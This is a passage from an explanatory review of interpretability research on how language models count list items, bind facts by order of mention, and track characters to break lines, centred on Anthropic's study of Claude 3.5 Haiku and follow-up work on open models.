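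All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens per item. This suggests that splitting words into many tokens doesn't cause the errors. When a model's answer was wrong, a probe still gave the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. However, after training on lists of up to ten items, the probe predicted about ten for every longer list, so the encoded count doesn't simply continue along a straight line.

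Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether models that make the same error have the same internal fault. Multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20 percent of the odd-length failures in Qwen 32B and 25 percent in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 27B. Even in Qwen 32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182. Prompting Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B to write out the items before giving the number was much simpler and worked better, raising accuracy to between 97 and 100 percent.

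### Counter states in written reasoning

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined why reasoning in writing helps models count. The models had to count city records scattered through a long passage, either answering at once or reasoning in writing first. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. Averaged over all passage lengths and record counts, written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

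When a model answers at once, its attention heads must attend to all the records from a single token. When it writes out its reasoning, certain heads attend to just the next record due at each step. The activations differ too. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers estimated how many records had appeared so far by finding which number's average activation was closest to the activation at the end of each record. The estimate was right 46 percent of the time in the original passage and 98 percent of the time in the written list. Written reasoning can still fail at any step. A model that misses one record in a hundred will get through 20 records without a miss about 82 percent of the time.

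The researchers tested whether these counter states guide the reasoning, using written lists without numbers so that the model couldn't read its progress from item numbers. They replaced one item's activations with those from the next item. If the activations track progress, the model should then skip an item. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma 4 E4B in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back an item's own activations instead, Qwen never skipped an item and Gemma did so twice. In 44 of the 45 successful trials, the model then continued to the following item without further intervention.

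This shows that the activations determine where the model resumes, but not that they do so by encoding a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the transplanted activations also contain the content of the record. A model could resume after the record about Lisbon without representing that it was the sixth. For the final total, the written list matters more than the original passage. Erasing the activations of the written items cut Qwen's accuracy from 97 to 1 percent, while erasing those of the original records made no difference.

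Dai and Fan, by contrast, ran 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. The results probably differ because a written "Lisbon" points back to one particular record, while a written "a" could refer to any of the letters in the string.

### Reaching a fact by its order of mention

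To answer "What does Bob eat?" about a text, a model has to know which food belongs to Bob. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with a shared signal, a binding ID. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of this signal is the order in which the pairs appear. In a text that put coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, they shifted the activation for "Z" along one direction. After one step, Llama 2 7B answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. Some steps repeated or skipped an item.

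*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention can use such an index. One copy of the index is stored with the information to be retrieved and serves as its address, while another copy at a later token serves as a pointer to it. An attention head matches the two through its QK circuit and brings the information forward through its OV circuit. The name "Bob" can't carry information about the food, because the food comes later in the sentence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the name can still hold an address that a later token associates with the food.

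Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied the pointer. The experiment starts with a list of facts and two questions about it, one about the first fact and one about the second. Subtracting the activation at the end of the first question from that at the end of the second, and averaging over many lists, gives what Zhou calls the ordinal vector. The hypothesis behind it is

activation = context + address of fact p + a small error

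where p is the fact's order of mention. The context term is the same for both questions, so it cancels, and the ordinal vector is the address of fact 2 minus the address of fact 1. If all texts share these addresses, the vector should work on a list it has never met.

One such list began "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Adding the vector to a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth", although the vector contains no information about amaranth or Freya. In lists of four facts, such vectors produced the intended answer in 84.1 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 percent for Gemma 3 4B and 36.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

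The address depends on the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, activations for questions about people like Carol were closer to the address for their fact's position than to the one for their name's position in at least 96 percent of cases. This seems to emerge early in training. After 5 billion tokens, the open model OLMo 2 7B organised such questions by the person named, but by 42 billion it had switched to order of mention.

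### The cell-based account

A text can state several facts about one person, and numbering items in a single order of mention doesn't show which facts share a person or a relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that models use two indices, which number entities and relations separately in the order they first appear. Each pair of indices, with the entity first, identifies a cell. If a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, then Phoenix belongs in cell (1, 1), Perm in (1, 2), Austin in (2, 1) and Berlin in (2, 2).

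The researchers could read both indices from the activations of the place names in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Plotted along the two best directions, these activations formed a rough grid. When the researchers moved a name's activation across this plane, the model's score for that name was highest in the name's own cell and fell smoothly with distance. Stronger disturbances along the same directions reduced accuracy, while disturbances along random directions had little effect.

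In another test, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third people. The grid stayed mostly intact, and a probe trained on the shuffled texts still explained about 80 percent of the variance in the original ones. The relation index therefore depends on more than a fact's place in the sentence. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also ended up close together, so the index isn't purely a number.

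### Four facts under both accounts

If each person has only one fact and the relation never changes, the two accounts are indistinguishable. The cells are (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1), where the first number is the order of mention and the second is always 1. One of Zhou's experiments distinguished the accounts by using two people and two relations. Suppose the original order is the one in the table, and the new order is "Alice eats the apple. Bob carries the peach. Alice carries the pear. Bob eats the plum."

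| Fact | Original order of mention | New order of mention | Cell in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice eats the apple | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Alice carries the pear | 2 | 3 | (1, 2) |
| Bob eats the plum | 3 | 4 | (2, 1) |
| Bob carries the peach | 4 | 2 | (2, 2) |

When the question changes from "What does Bob eat?" to "What does Bob carry?", the activation in the cell-based account moves from (2, 1) to (2, 2) in both texts, so a vector calibrated on the original order should still work. In the order-of-mention account, it moves from fact 3 to fact 4 in the original text but from fact 4 to fact 2 in the reordered one, which requires a different vector.

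For changes of relation like this one, the original vector gave the intended answer in 22.6 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 61.6 percent for the vector chosen according to the new order of mention. In Gemma the difference was in the same direction, but the rates were lower, at 5.5 and 19.9 percent. Neither vector worked in Llama. For changes of person, the results favoured order of mention in all three models, though one of the two rearrangements Zhou used puts Bob before Alice, which would change the cells as well.

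These results favour order of mention for direct questions, at least in Qwen and Gemma, but they don't rule out cells. Qwen's 22.6 percent is well above the 5.7 percent for random directions, so the relation may have some influence. Zhou edited the end of the question, while much of the evidence for cells comes from the answer words in the text. A model could store facts in a grid and still retrieve them by order. But Dai and colleagues also changed answers by steering the last token along the grid's directions, so the two accounts do conflict there. Their questions took the form "given Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to infer the relation, which may make a relation index more useful. Running both kinds of question on the same rearranged texts would help settle this.

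In both accounts, models use a small set of directions to record a fact's place in a structure, largely independently of the names involved. In long lists, position isn't always enough to find the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, patched activations in lists of 20 groups such as "Ann loves pie". Position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups, but did so in only about 20 percent of cases in the middle, where the position signal often pointed to a neighbouring group. For middle groups, models relied more on the name in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer word. The spacing of Zhou's addresses may explain why the position signal is less precise there. In lists of up to eight facts, later addresses lie closer together, and the first fact is the easiest to reach.

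## How does a model know that a line of text is full?

Language models often miscount a list of a dozen words, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the characters in a line well enough to break it in the right place. Its input includes neither the individual characters nor the width of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces the computation from the first layer to the predicted newline.

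In the earlier example, the line "element with atomic number 13, also called" uses 42 of the 50 characters allowed, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10, including the space before it and the full stop after it. To predict a newline here, the model has to estimate the characters used, the maximum line width, the room left and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

Gurnee and colleagues first checked that Haiku can do this at many widths by removing the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapping it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave newlines a high probability in the right places at every width. The researchers then searched for the quantities behind these predictions with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once, which had 10 million features.

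### Estimating the count from tokens

A token's initial vector already contains information about the token's length, and the dictionary has features for short, medium and long tokens. The model still has to add up the lengths since the last newline.

An LSTM, such as the one with the line-length cell of 2015, can update a running value at every character. A transformer has to work out the total afresh at each token, and an attention head can only take a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way to get a sum from an average. Suppose a head gives each token since the newline the same small weight α, and puts the rest of its attention on the newline itself, which contributes nothing. If the tokens have lengths ℓ₁ to ℓⱼ, the size of the head's output is

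α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)

which is proportional to the number of characters. With α = 0.02, the 42 characters in the example give 0.84. The method stops working after 1/α tokens, or 50 in this case, because no attention is left for the newline.

The heads in Haiku are cruder than this, and several work together. Each one attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention still on the newline therefore gives a rough count of the tokens, and the lengths of the other tokens help correct it. The table describes one head in the first layer, which attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight.

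| Where the head attends | Counts it promotes | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Recent tokens of ordinary length | about 40 | |
| Recent tokens, mostly under 4 characters | 10 to 35 | above 40 |
| Recent tokens, mostly 5 characters or more | above 40 | 10 to 35 |

If the head attends partly to the newline and partly to other tokens, its output is a blend of these cases.

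If the tokenizer joins each space to the word after it and treats the comma as a separate token, the line up to "called" has eight tokens, averaging 5.25 characters each. By the eighth token, most of the head's attention has moved off the newline, so its estimate starts at about 40, and the fairly long tokens raise it to near the true count of 42.

This head can't distinguish a line of 15 tokens from one of 25, because in both cases it attends only to recent tokens. Other heads stop attending to the newline at different points in the line, so together they cover more of it. The summed outputs of five first-layer heads account for 93 percent of the variance in the true count. Adding the important second-layer heads, for 11 heads in all, raises this to 97 percent. The second-layer heads work in a similar way but can also use the first layer's estimate. The researchers left the MLPs out of this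 analysis because attention heads affect the count about four times as much. Their account is therefore incomplete, though it probably covers most of the counting step.

### Ten features along one curve

In the dictionary, a family of features represents the estimate. Two of them are active at "called", one covering counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other roughly 45 to 65. To find the rest, the researchers averaged every feature's activation at each character count and looked for features that varied smoothly and strongly with the count. They found ten in total. The features for later parts of the line cover wider ranges. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either could alone.

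The researchers also averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these averages, whereas 150 unrelated averages would have needed almost as many dimensions as there are counts. In these six dimensions, the counts lie in order along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix when only the first three dimensions are plotted. The ten features mark points along the curve. When the researchers rebuilt the stream from those features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the marked points. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes similar curves in several open models, usually with most of the variation in three dimensions.

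The linear probe described earlier can read the count even though the counts lie on a curve. Similarly, someone climbing a spiral staircase gains height at a steady rate, so their height shows how far they have climbed. The probe explains 98.5 percent of the variance, but its reading is less exact than that figure suggests. When the researchers trained probes to choose among the 150 possible counts, the typical error was about five characters.

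The model represents the count on a curve in six dimensions, where neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant counts point in different directions, and all the vectors can have about the same length. If the model instead stored the count as a single number, along a line from the origin, rescaling would remove most of the difference between large counts such as 149 and 150, as it does with GPT-2's token positions. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions and would handle small errors badly, because a mistaken estimate of 43 would have nothing in common with 42.

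### Why the curve ripples

In Haiku, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises above it again, rather than decreasing steadily. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillation that can surround a sharp peak in signal processing.

A string of beads on the surface of a ball illustrates why similarity rises at larger distances. Each bead should be near its neighbours on the string and as far as possible from all the others. A single loop around the equator leaves most of the ball empty. The beads can spread out more if the string winds back and forth like the seam on a baseball, but then parts that are far apart along its length pass fairly close to each other. These near passes correspond to the rise in similarity. With enough dimensions, the string could keep turning in new directions and would never have to pass near itself.

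In a simulation of the same situation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions each attracted their six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarity between two points rose and fell as the distance between them along the curve increased. In three dimensions, the points formed a curve shaped like the seam on a baseball.

The mathematics is easiest if the counts go round in a circle, so that there are no ends to worry about. Give each count an angle θ and five coordinates:

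v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every such vector has length one. Multiplying two of them together, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives their similarity, which depends only on the difference d between their angles:

s(d) = (1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

| Difference in angle | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 72° | 0 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 |
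| 180° | 0.2 |

If the sum had many more waves, they would nearly cancel except close to zero, leaving one narrow peak. Five dimensions have room for only two frequencies, so the waves don't fully cancel, and what remains is the ringing. Haiku's real curve isn't made of perfectly regular waves, because its features widen along the line. But perfectly regular waves capture at most 10 percent less of the variation than the best possible directions do.

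Gurnee and colleagues thus see the ripples as a good compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinct. Karkada and colleagues instead derive ripples from the statistics of text. Their theory predicts a set of waves for months and years, of which the slow ones give the curve its overall shape and the faster ones produce the ripples. This matches the curves they found for years, but they did not test character counts. The theory's application to character counts is also less clear, because "42 characters into the line" isn't a word that can appear near other words. Both explanations involve a pattern of similarity that depends only on distance and is compressed into a limited number of dimensions.

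### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the character count at the current token and the line width at newline tokens, where a separate family of features responds to the length of the line that just ended. In the "aluminum" prompt, an attribution graph that included the attention step linked a feature for a count of 35 to 50 characters with a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

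The curves for count and width are poorly aligned in the residual stream, where the highest cosine between a count direction and a width direction is only about 0.25. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, use their QK circuits to rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. These heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when the count is just below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no alignment between the curves.

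A single circle is enough to show how the rotation works. Let each character take up 2.4 degrees, so that 150 characters make a full turn. A count of 42 is then at 100.8 degrees and a width of 50 is at 120. Suppose a head turns every count forward by 19.2 degrees, or eight characters. The count of 42 moves to 120 degrees, where it lines up with the width of 50, and the match, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is 1. If the width were 100, they would be 120 degrees apart and the match would be −0.5. The same rotation works at every width, since the match is always 1 when eight characters remain.

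If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 would give a score of 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100. The score would be higher on the line with more room, so no fixed threshold would indicate that a line was nearly full.

The extra dimensions make the comparison sharper. On the slow circle, a line with 8 characters left has a match of 1, and a line with 12 left has almost the same match, 0.99. On a circle that turns five times as fast, the match for 12 characters drops to 0.67. The ripples in the curve provide this kind of faster variation.

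Rotation also requires one linear operation to slide every count forward along the curve by the same amount. A curve made of regular waves allows this, but the curves from the bead-like simulation generally don't. Haiku's curve does, so close packing alone can't explain its shape.

Ringing can also make a count partly match a width that is far too large or small. Softmax, which turns a head's scores into attention weights, limits the effect of these false matches. If the right match scores 10 and a false one scores 2, the right one gets about 3,000 times as much weight.

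### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head responds most strongly at one distance from the end of the line and more weakly on either side, so its output can be similar at two different distances. One head in Haiku responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so a model with only this head might start a ten-letter word with 5 characters left.

Haiku solves this with sets of about three boundary heads in each of several layers. The heads in a set have different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the output of the ambiguous head changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain. Another head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the last one's between 5 and 15. At "called", with 8 characters left, both the ambiguous head and the last one give informative output.

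Each head's output lies almost along a straight line. The sum of the three forms a curve in two dimensions, with the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions capture 92 percent of the sum's variation with that number. The character count needed six dimensions because it runs to 150, whereas this analysis covers only the last 40 characters before the limit.

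The additional heads are also evidence for the geometric account. After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted that others must exist, because its nearly straight output alone could not produce the necessary curve, and they then found them.

### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the network, Haiku has features that detect an approaching limit. They respond to the remaining space regardless of the next word, so they would be equally active before "aluminum" and "tin". Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. One of these is the most influential feature in the attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt. It raises the score of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum", and its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the limit.

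Other late features are active when the next word only just fits, and they lower the score of the newline. Some features of both types also lower the scores of long tokens in general. This is useful if the model has guessed the wrong word, because whatever comes next on the line must be short enough to fit.

Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, which makes the comparison easy. Call these directions u and v, both of length one, and ignore the slight curvature. The stream then contains

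8u + 10v

and a component with input weights v − u receives 10 − 8 = 2. A positive result means that the word is too long. "Tin" needs only five characters with the same punctuation, so the result is 5 − 8 = −3 and the line can continue. If u and v were the same direction, the stream would contain 18u in the first case, and the model couldn't distinguish ten characters needed and eight available from eight needed and ten available.

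To test this on real text, the researchers used a flat boundary in the three main dimensions of these averages to predict newlines. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that it scores a random place where a newline comes next above a random place where none does 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others occur because Haiku doesn't always guess the next word correctly.

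Several words may be plausible, however. If the model gave "tin" a probability of 0.6 and "aluminum" 0.4, and only "tin" fit on the line, the ideal forecast would leave 0.6 on "tin" and move 0.4 to the newline. Haiku does not seem to work this way. The researchers compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions differed by more than such a transfer would produce.

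### Removing and replacing the counts

The evidence so far shows how activations and weights align. The ablation and patching experiments mentioned earlier tested whether Haiku relies on the curve. The ablation removed the main dimensions of the character count at one early layer and, for comparison, removed random dimensions. Removing the character-count dimensions substantially worsened only newline predictions. If those dimensions had carried much general information about the text, predictions of ordinary words would have worsened too.

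Ablation shows that the model needs these dimensions to predict newlines, but not that it reads a count from them. For this, the researchers replaced one count with another at the end of the "aluminum" prompt:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They did this for many values of c, in three neighbouring early layers. They edited the last two tokens, "also" and "called", and set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep the two consistent. The line width was 50, so the ten characters of "aluminum" and its punctuation fit if the count is 40 or less, and a low enough c should remove the newline. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

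The substitution can't show that characters alone matter, because the averages for different counts also differ in anything that normally varies with the count, such as the number of tokens since the newline. Two further experiments help because they target the later quantity, the number of characters remaining. Removing its two dimensions again harmed mainly newline prediction, and substituting other values at "called" raised or lowered the newline's probability.

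A clean curve may be only part of the mechanism. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that removing a similar curve from Llama-3.1-8B made its line breaks much worse, but patching in a cleaner version only reduced the average error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

### Two characters that mislead the model

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. They examined the counting heads in other kinds of text and found an exception in diffs, which show the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, "@@" marks off the line numbers of a change, and code may follow on the same line. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended to "@@" instead. This makes sense because the code's length should be measured from the marker.

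The researchers then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model's prediction of a newline broke down. The affected heads act at the newline, so the error may be in the width rather than the count. If the model measured an earlier line from the "@@", the width would be too small, and the count at "called" might no longer be just below it.

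Any odd insertion might disturb the model, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Half repeated one character and half did not, which made no clear difference. On the original prompt, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this only moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@", had a large effect, and most of these are common in code or as separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the newline's probability more.

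That correlation supports the proposed cause but doesn't prove it, because strings from code could also affect the prediction through other parts of the model. A stronger test would insert "@@" while keeping these heads' attention at its original values. If the heads are responsible, the model should predict the newline again.

The effect also appears outside wrapped text. When the model had to choose the shorter of two lines, inserting "@@" into one of them changed its answer, regardless of the order of the options. The model seemed to measure that line only from the marker onwards. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, the model still chose the other line.

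The researchers compare this with visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. In both cases, a usually informative cue may distort an estimate when it appears in the wrong setting. The researchers do not claim that the underlying processes are the same.

### Describing the mechanism with features or with curves

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the mechanism can be described correctly using either features or curves, but that the feature description is needlessly complicated. It represents the count as a set of ten activations and the width as another set, which makes a boundary head a table of connection strengths between the two. If there were also ten width features, each head's table would have 100 entries. In the curve description, the same head performs a single rotation.

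The researchers call the extra detail a complexity tax. A list of features and their connections may describe a computation accurately without showing that a hundred of the connections follow one rule. This matters for attribution graphs in general, because a reader who sees only separate features may not notice that they lie on a single curve.

The researchers still relied on the features to learn which quantities to look for, having first tried probes and patching without much success. The geometric description also took a lot of work, and it was possible because the quantities were ordinary numbers that the researchers could vary at will. They had only the features for the parts of the computation that concern meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum". They therefore call for methods that would find such curves automatically.

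The researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes and found count features with very similar ranges in each, which suggests that the ten features are not an accident of the dictionary's size. Size can still affect how features divide, as when a larger dictionary split one base64 feature into three. There was some splitting among the count features too. Three covered the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at any line width, another responded more on wide lines, and the last responded more close to the limit.

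### Place cells and boundary cells

The features resemble certain cells in the brains of mice and other mammals. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular location, and different cells cover different locations. The character-count features cover a line of text much as place cells cover a straight track. Boundary cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance from a wall, and the features that follow the boundary heads similarly respond at certain distances from the end of the line. The character-count features respond to wider ranges as the count grows, and brains also represent large numbers less precisely than small ones.

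The researchers consider these parallels suggestive but not perfect. Place cells are physical units that experimenters can record directly, while the ten features are directions in the residual stream found with a learned dictionary. A neuron would be a closer counterpart to a cell, but the study doesn't report neurons that behave this way. Animals also use sight and their own movement to locate themselves, whereas Haiku infers its position from token lengths. Some properties of the curve reflect the model's constraints, such as having to share the residual stream with many other kinds of information. The likeness may arise because brains and language models both have to represent a continuous quantity with many overlapping units, but it doesn't show that they do so by the same steps.

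### How several lines imply one width

The largest gap in the account concerns the width. Boundary heads compare the count with the length of an earlier line, but a single line rarely reveals the exact limit. The Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, shows how much several lines can reveal together:

| Line ends with | Length | Length with the next word | Possible widths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
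| "our" | 34 | 42 | 34 to 41 |
| "continent," | 40 | 42 | 40 or 41 |
| "and" | 39 | 49 | 40 or 41 |
| "all" | 37 | 41 | 40 |

Each line break gives a lower limit on the width, because the line fit, and an upper limit, because the next word did not. After four lines, only a width of 40 is possible.

Gurnee and colleagues did not determine whether Haiku draws on both limits. They suggest that the model might use the length of the longest line so far, which would be 40 here, or an average weighted towards recent lines, which would be less than 40. The two rules would lead to different breaks whenever a word ends in the last few characters before the true limit. The researchers found that the model uses partly different heads to measure finished lines than to count along the current one, probably because the counting heads attend to the latest newline, which doesn't work the same way when the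 current token is itself a newline.

They also leave open how the model adapts when the width changes partway through a document, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, and how it treats special cases such as a link or a footnote command. Words made of several tokens pose another problem. If a tokenizer split "aluminum" into "alumin" and "um", the first piece and its space would take seven characters and fit into the eight that remain, but the whole word would not. To break the line correctly, the model would need to account for the length of the whole word before writing any of it.

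## Is the same mechanism used for other texts and in other models?

Wrapping prose is one of many tasks in which a text has to stop at a set length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied another such task in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then searched for other texts that use the same components. Gurnee and Ameisen had also worked on the line-breaking study, so the team knew what kind of mechanism to look for.

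### Counting down to the end of a sentence

The prompts had the form "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets below 11 words, almost all of Llama's sentences were exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error at 24 words was still under four words.

To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched activations between prompts that had the same final word but different lengths. For example, an eight-word prompt might lead to "She looked at the moon through her telescope" and a ten-word prompt to "She looked at the moon through her brand new telescope". The researchers would cut off the ten-word sentence after "her", where the two sentences diverge, replace the activations at one token of its prompt with those from the eight-word prompt, and measure the score of "telescope" as the next word. If the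 score rises sharply, the new activations have changed the target length.

Patching at the token "-word", which follows the number in every prompt, had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18, but very little after that. The length therefore reaches "-word" in the early layers, and later tokens stop getting it from that token after layer 18.

The researchers then measured how much each attention head in layer 18 carried from "-word" to the words of the sentence. Of the three heads that stood out, one contributes most fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the last is strongest near the end. Their combined contribution rises smoothly and peaks just before the target length, whether the sentence is short or long. These "countdown heads", as the researchers call them, have overlapping ranges that resemble those of the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

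The researchers identified these heads by the size of their output, not by removing them and checking whether the sentences came out the wrong length. Their role is still likely, because patching showed that no other head in layer 18 carried much information from "-word".

### Lengths that the text never states

The model has to infer the width of wrapped text, so the researchers tested whether the countdown heads also work with other lengths it has to infer. They wrote prompts with two random base64 strings of equal length, each between backticks, followed by a third. Llama tends to predict the third string's closing backtick when that string is about as long as the first two.

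The researchers suspected that the model stores each string's length at its closing backtick. In texts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the first two closing backticks with activations from texts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. If so, activations from 15-character strings, for example, should make the model predict that the third string ends after about 15 characters, even if the visible strings have 40. The predictions followed the substituted length almost as accurately as when the text contained the shorter strings.

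The same heads can use both stated and inferred lengths only if they can match both. Llama computes one set of keys for each group of eight heads, and all three countdown heads share one set. Dunefsky and colleagues compared these keys at "-word" with the keys at the closing delimiters of base64 strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind with the most similar key.

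The matched lengths fell close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect line. The slope is the conversion rate between units. If the key for 10 words best matched the key for 30 characters, the key for 12 words should match the key for about 36 characters. A high r² shows that the best matches line up regularly, but the matched keys may still not be very similar.

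The keys lie along a curve, and so do the queries that represent the current position in the string. For two of the heads, each query best matches the key whose stored length roughly equals the current position. For the head that is active early, the best match is a key with a somewhat longer length. The similarities between queries and keys also show the ringing found in Haiku. In random base64 strings, the numbers of characters and tokens rise together, so this experiment can't show which of the two the queries represent.

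### Searching ordinary text for other countdowns

The researchers then used the countdown signal to search unlabelled text. They averaged the attention output of layer 18 at positions a fixed distance from the end of the sentence, such as two words, and subtracted the average at all other positions to get a direction that serves as a probe for that distance. They ran these probes over 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations, and kept passages in which at least one token scored 1.0 or more, a threshold they chose heuristically.

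The table lists the examples they published.

| Text | What determines the length |
|---|---|
| Tweet inside a news article | the usual limit of 280 characters |
| DNA sequence | earlier sequences of the same length |
| SHA-256 hash | the prefix "sha256", which implies 64 characters |
| Haiku | the 5-7-5 syllable pattern |
| Cell in a plain-text table | the width of the cells above |
| Series of coin tosses | a number stated earlier in the reply |
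| Rounded number | the requested number of digits |

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled the high-scoring passages, and the researchers then chose the ones they found interesting. The examples therefore show a variety of uses but not how common each use is. For instance, we can't tell whether countdowns made up most of the high-scoring passages or only a few.

Some examples are also stronger evidence of counting than others. The characters of a hash look random, so little besides its length can indicate that it is about to end. A tweet can stop anywhere below 280 characters, and its wording may suggest that it is nearly over. A probe built from the ends of sentences might respond to such cues without any counting. It might also pick up signals from other heads, because it uses the whole layer's attention output.

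The researchers got the idea for the repeated-string experiments from the DNA passages, and patching in those experiments supports their account. They report no patching or ablation on the other texts in the table, so for those texts the only evidence is that the signal is present.

### The counting curve in open models

Researchers have also looked for Haiku's character count in other models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often several families of open models predicted a newline where one was due. It also trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table shows the results for five of these models.

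| Model | Newlines predicted | Variance in the count explained by the best probe | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across four sizes | 36% | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 74% | 3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 72% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 85% | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 87% | 11 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. Even the largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7 percent of the newlines, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, including how much formatted text it contains, but did not test this. GPT-2 represents token positions on a helix, and its poor result also shows that this can't replace a character count.

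Having a count that a probe can read isn't enough for a model to predict newlines well, either. The probe worked about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many newlines. It may be better at estimating the width or comparing it with the count.

The character count becomes clearest at a later layer in the open models than in Haiku. The best layer for the probe was never one of the first two, and in Gemma-3-4B it was layer 18. In most of the open models, the curve is also simpler than Haiku's, with three dimensions capturing at least 94 percent of the variation in the average activations. Part of the difference could come from the test, because T-Tech used a single line width. The characters used and the characters left therefore always add up to 150, and a linear probe can't distinguish one from the other.

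T-Tech also searched published sparse dictionaries for features whose activation depends on the character count. As in Haiku, many were most active over one stretch of the line. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B peaked about 62 characters in, and one in Gemma-2-9B at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model covered almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but didn't reflect their role in counting, as expected, since such labels are based on top-scoring tokens.

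Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B breaks lines much worse without the curve that represents its character count. The count was most readable at layer 5, where removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained a small set of extra weights to move the activation for each count towards its place on an ideal helix. This training used no feedback on the model's predictions, but it reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

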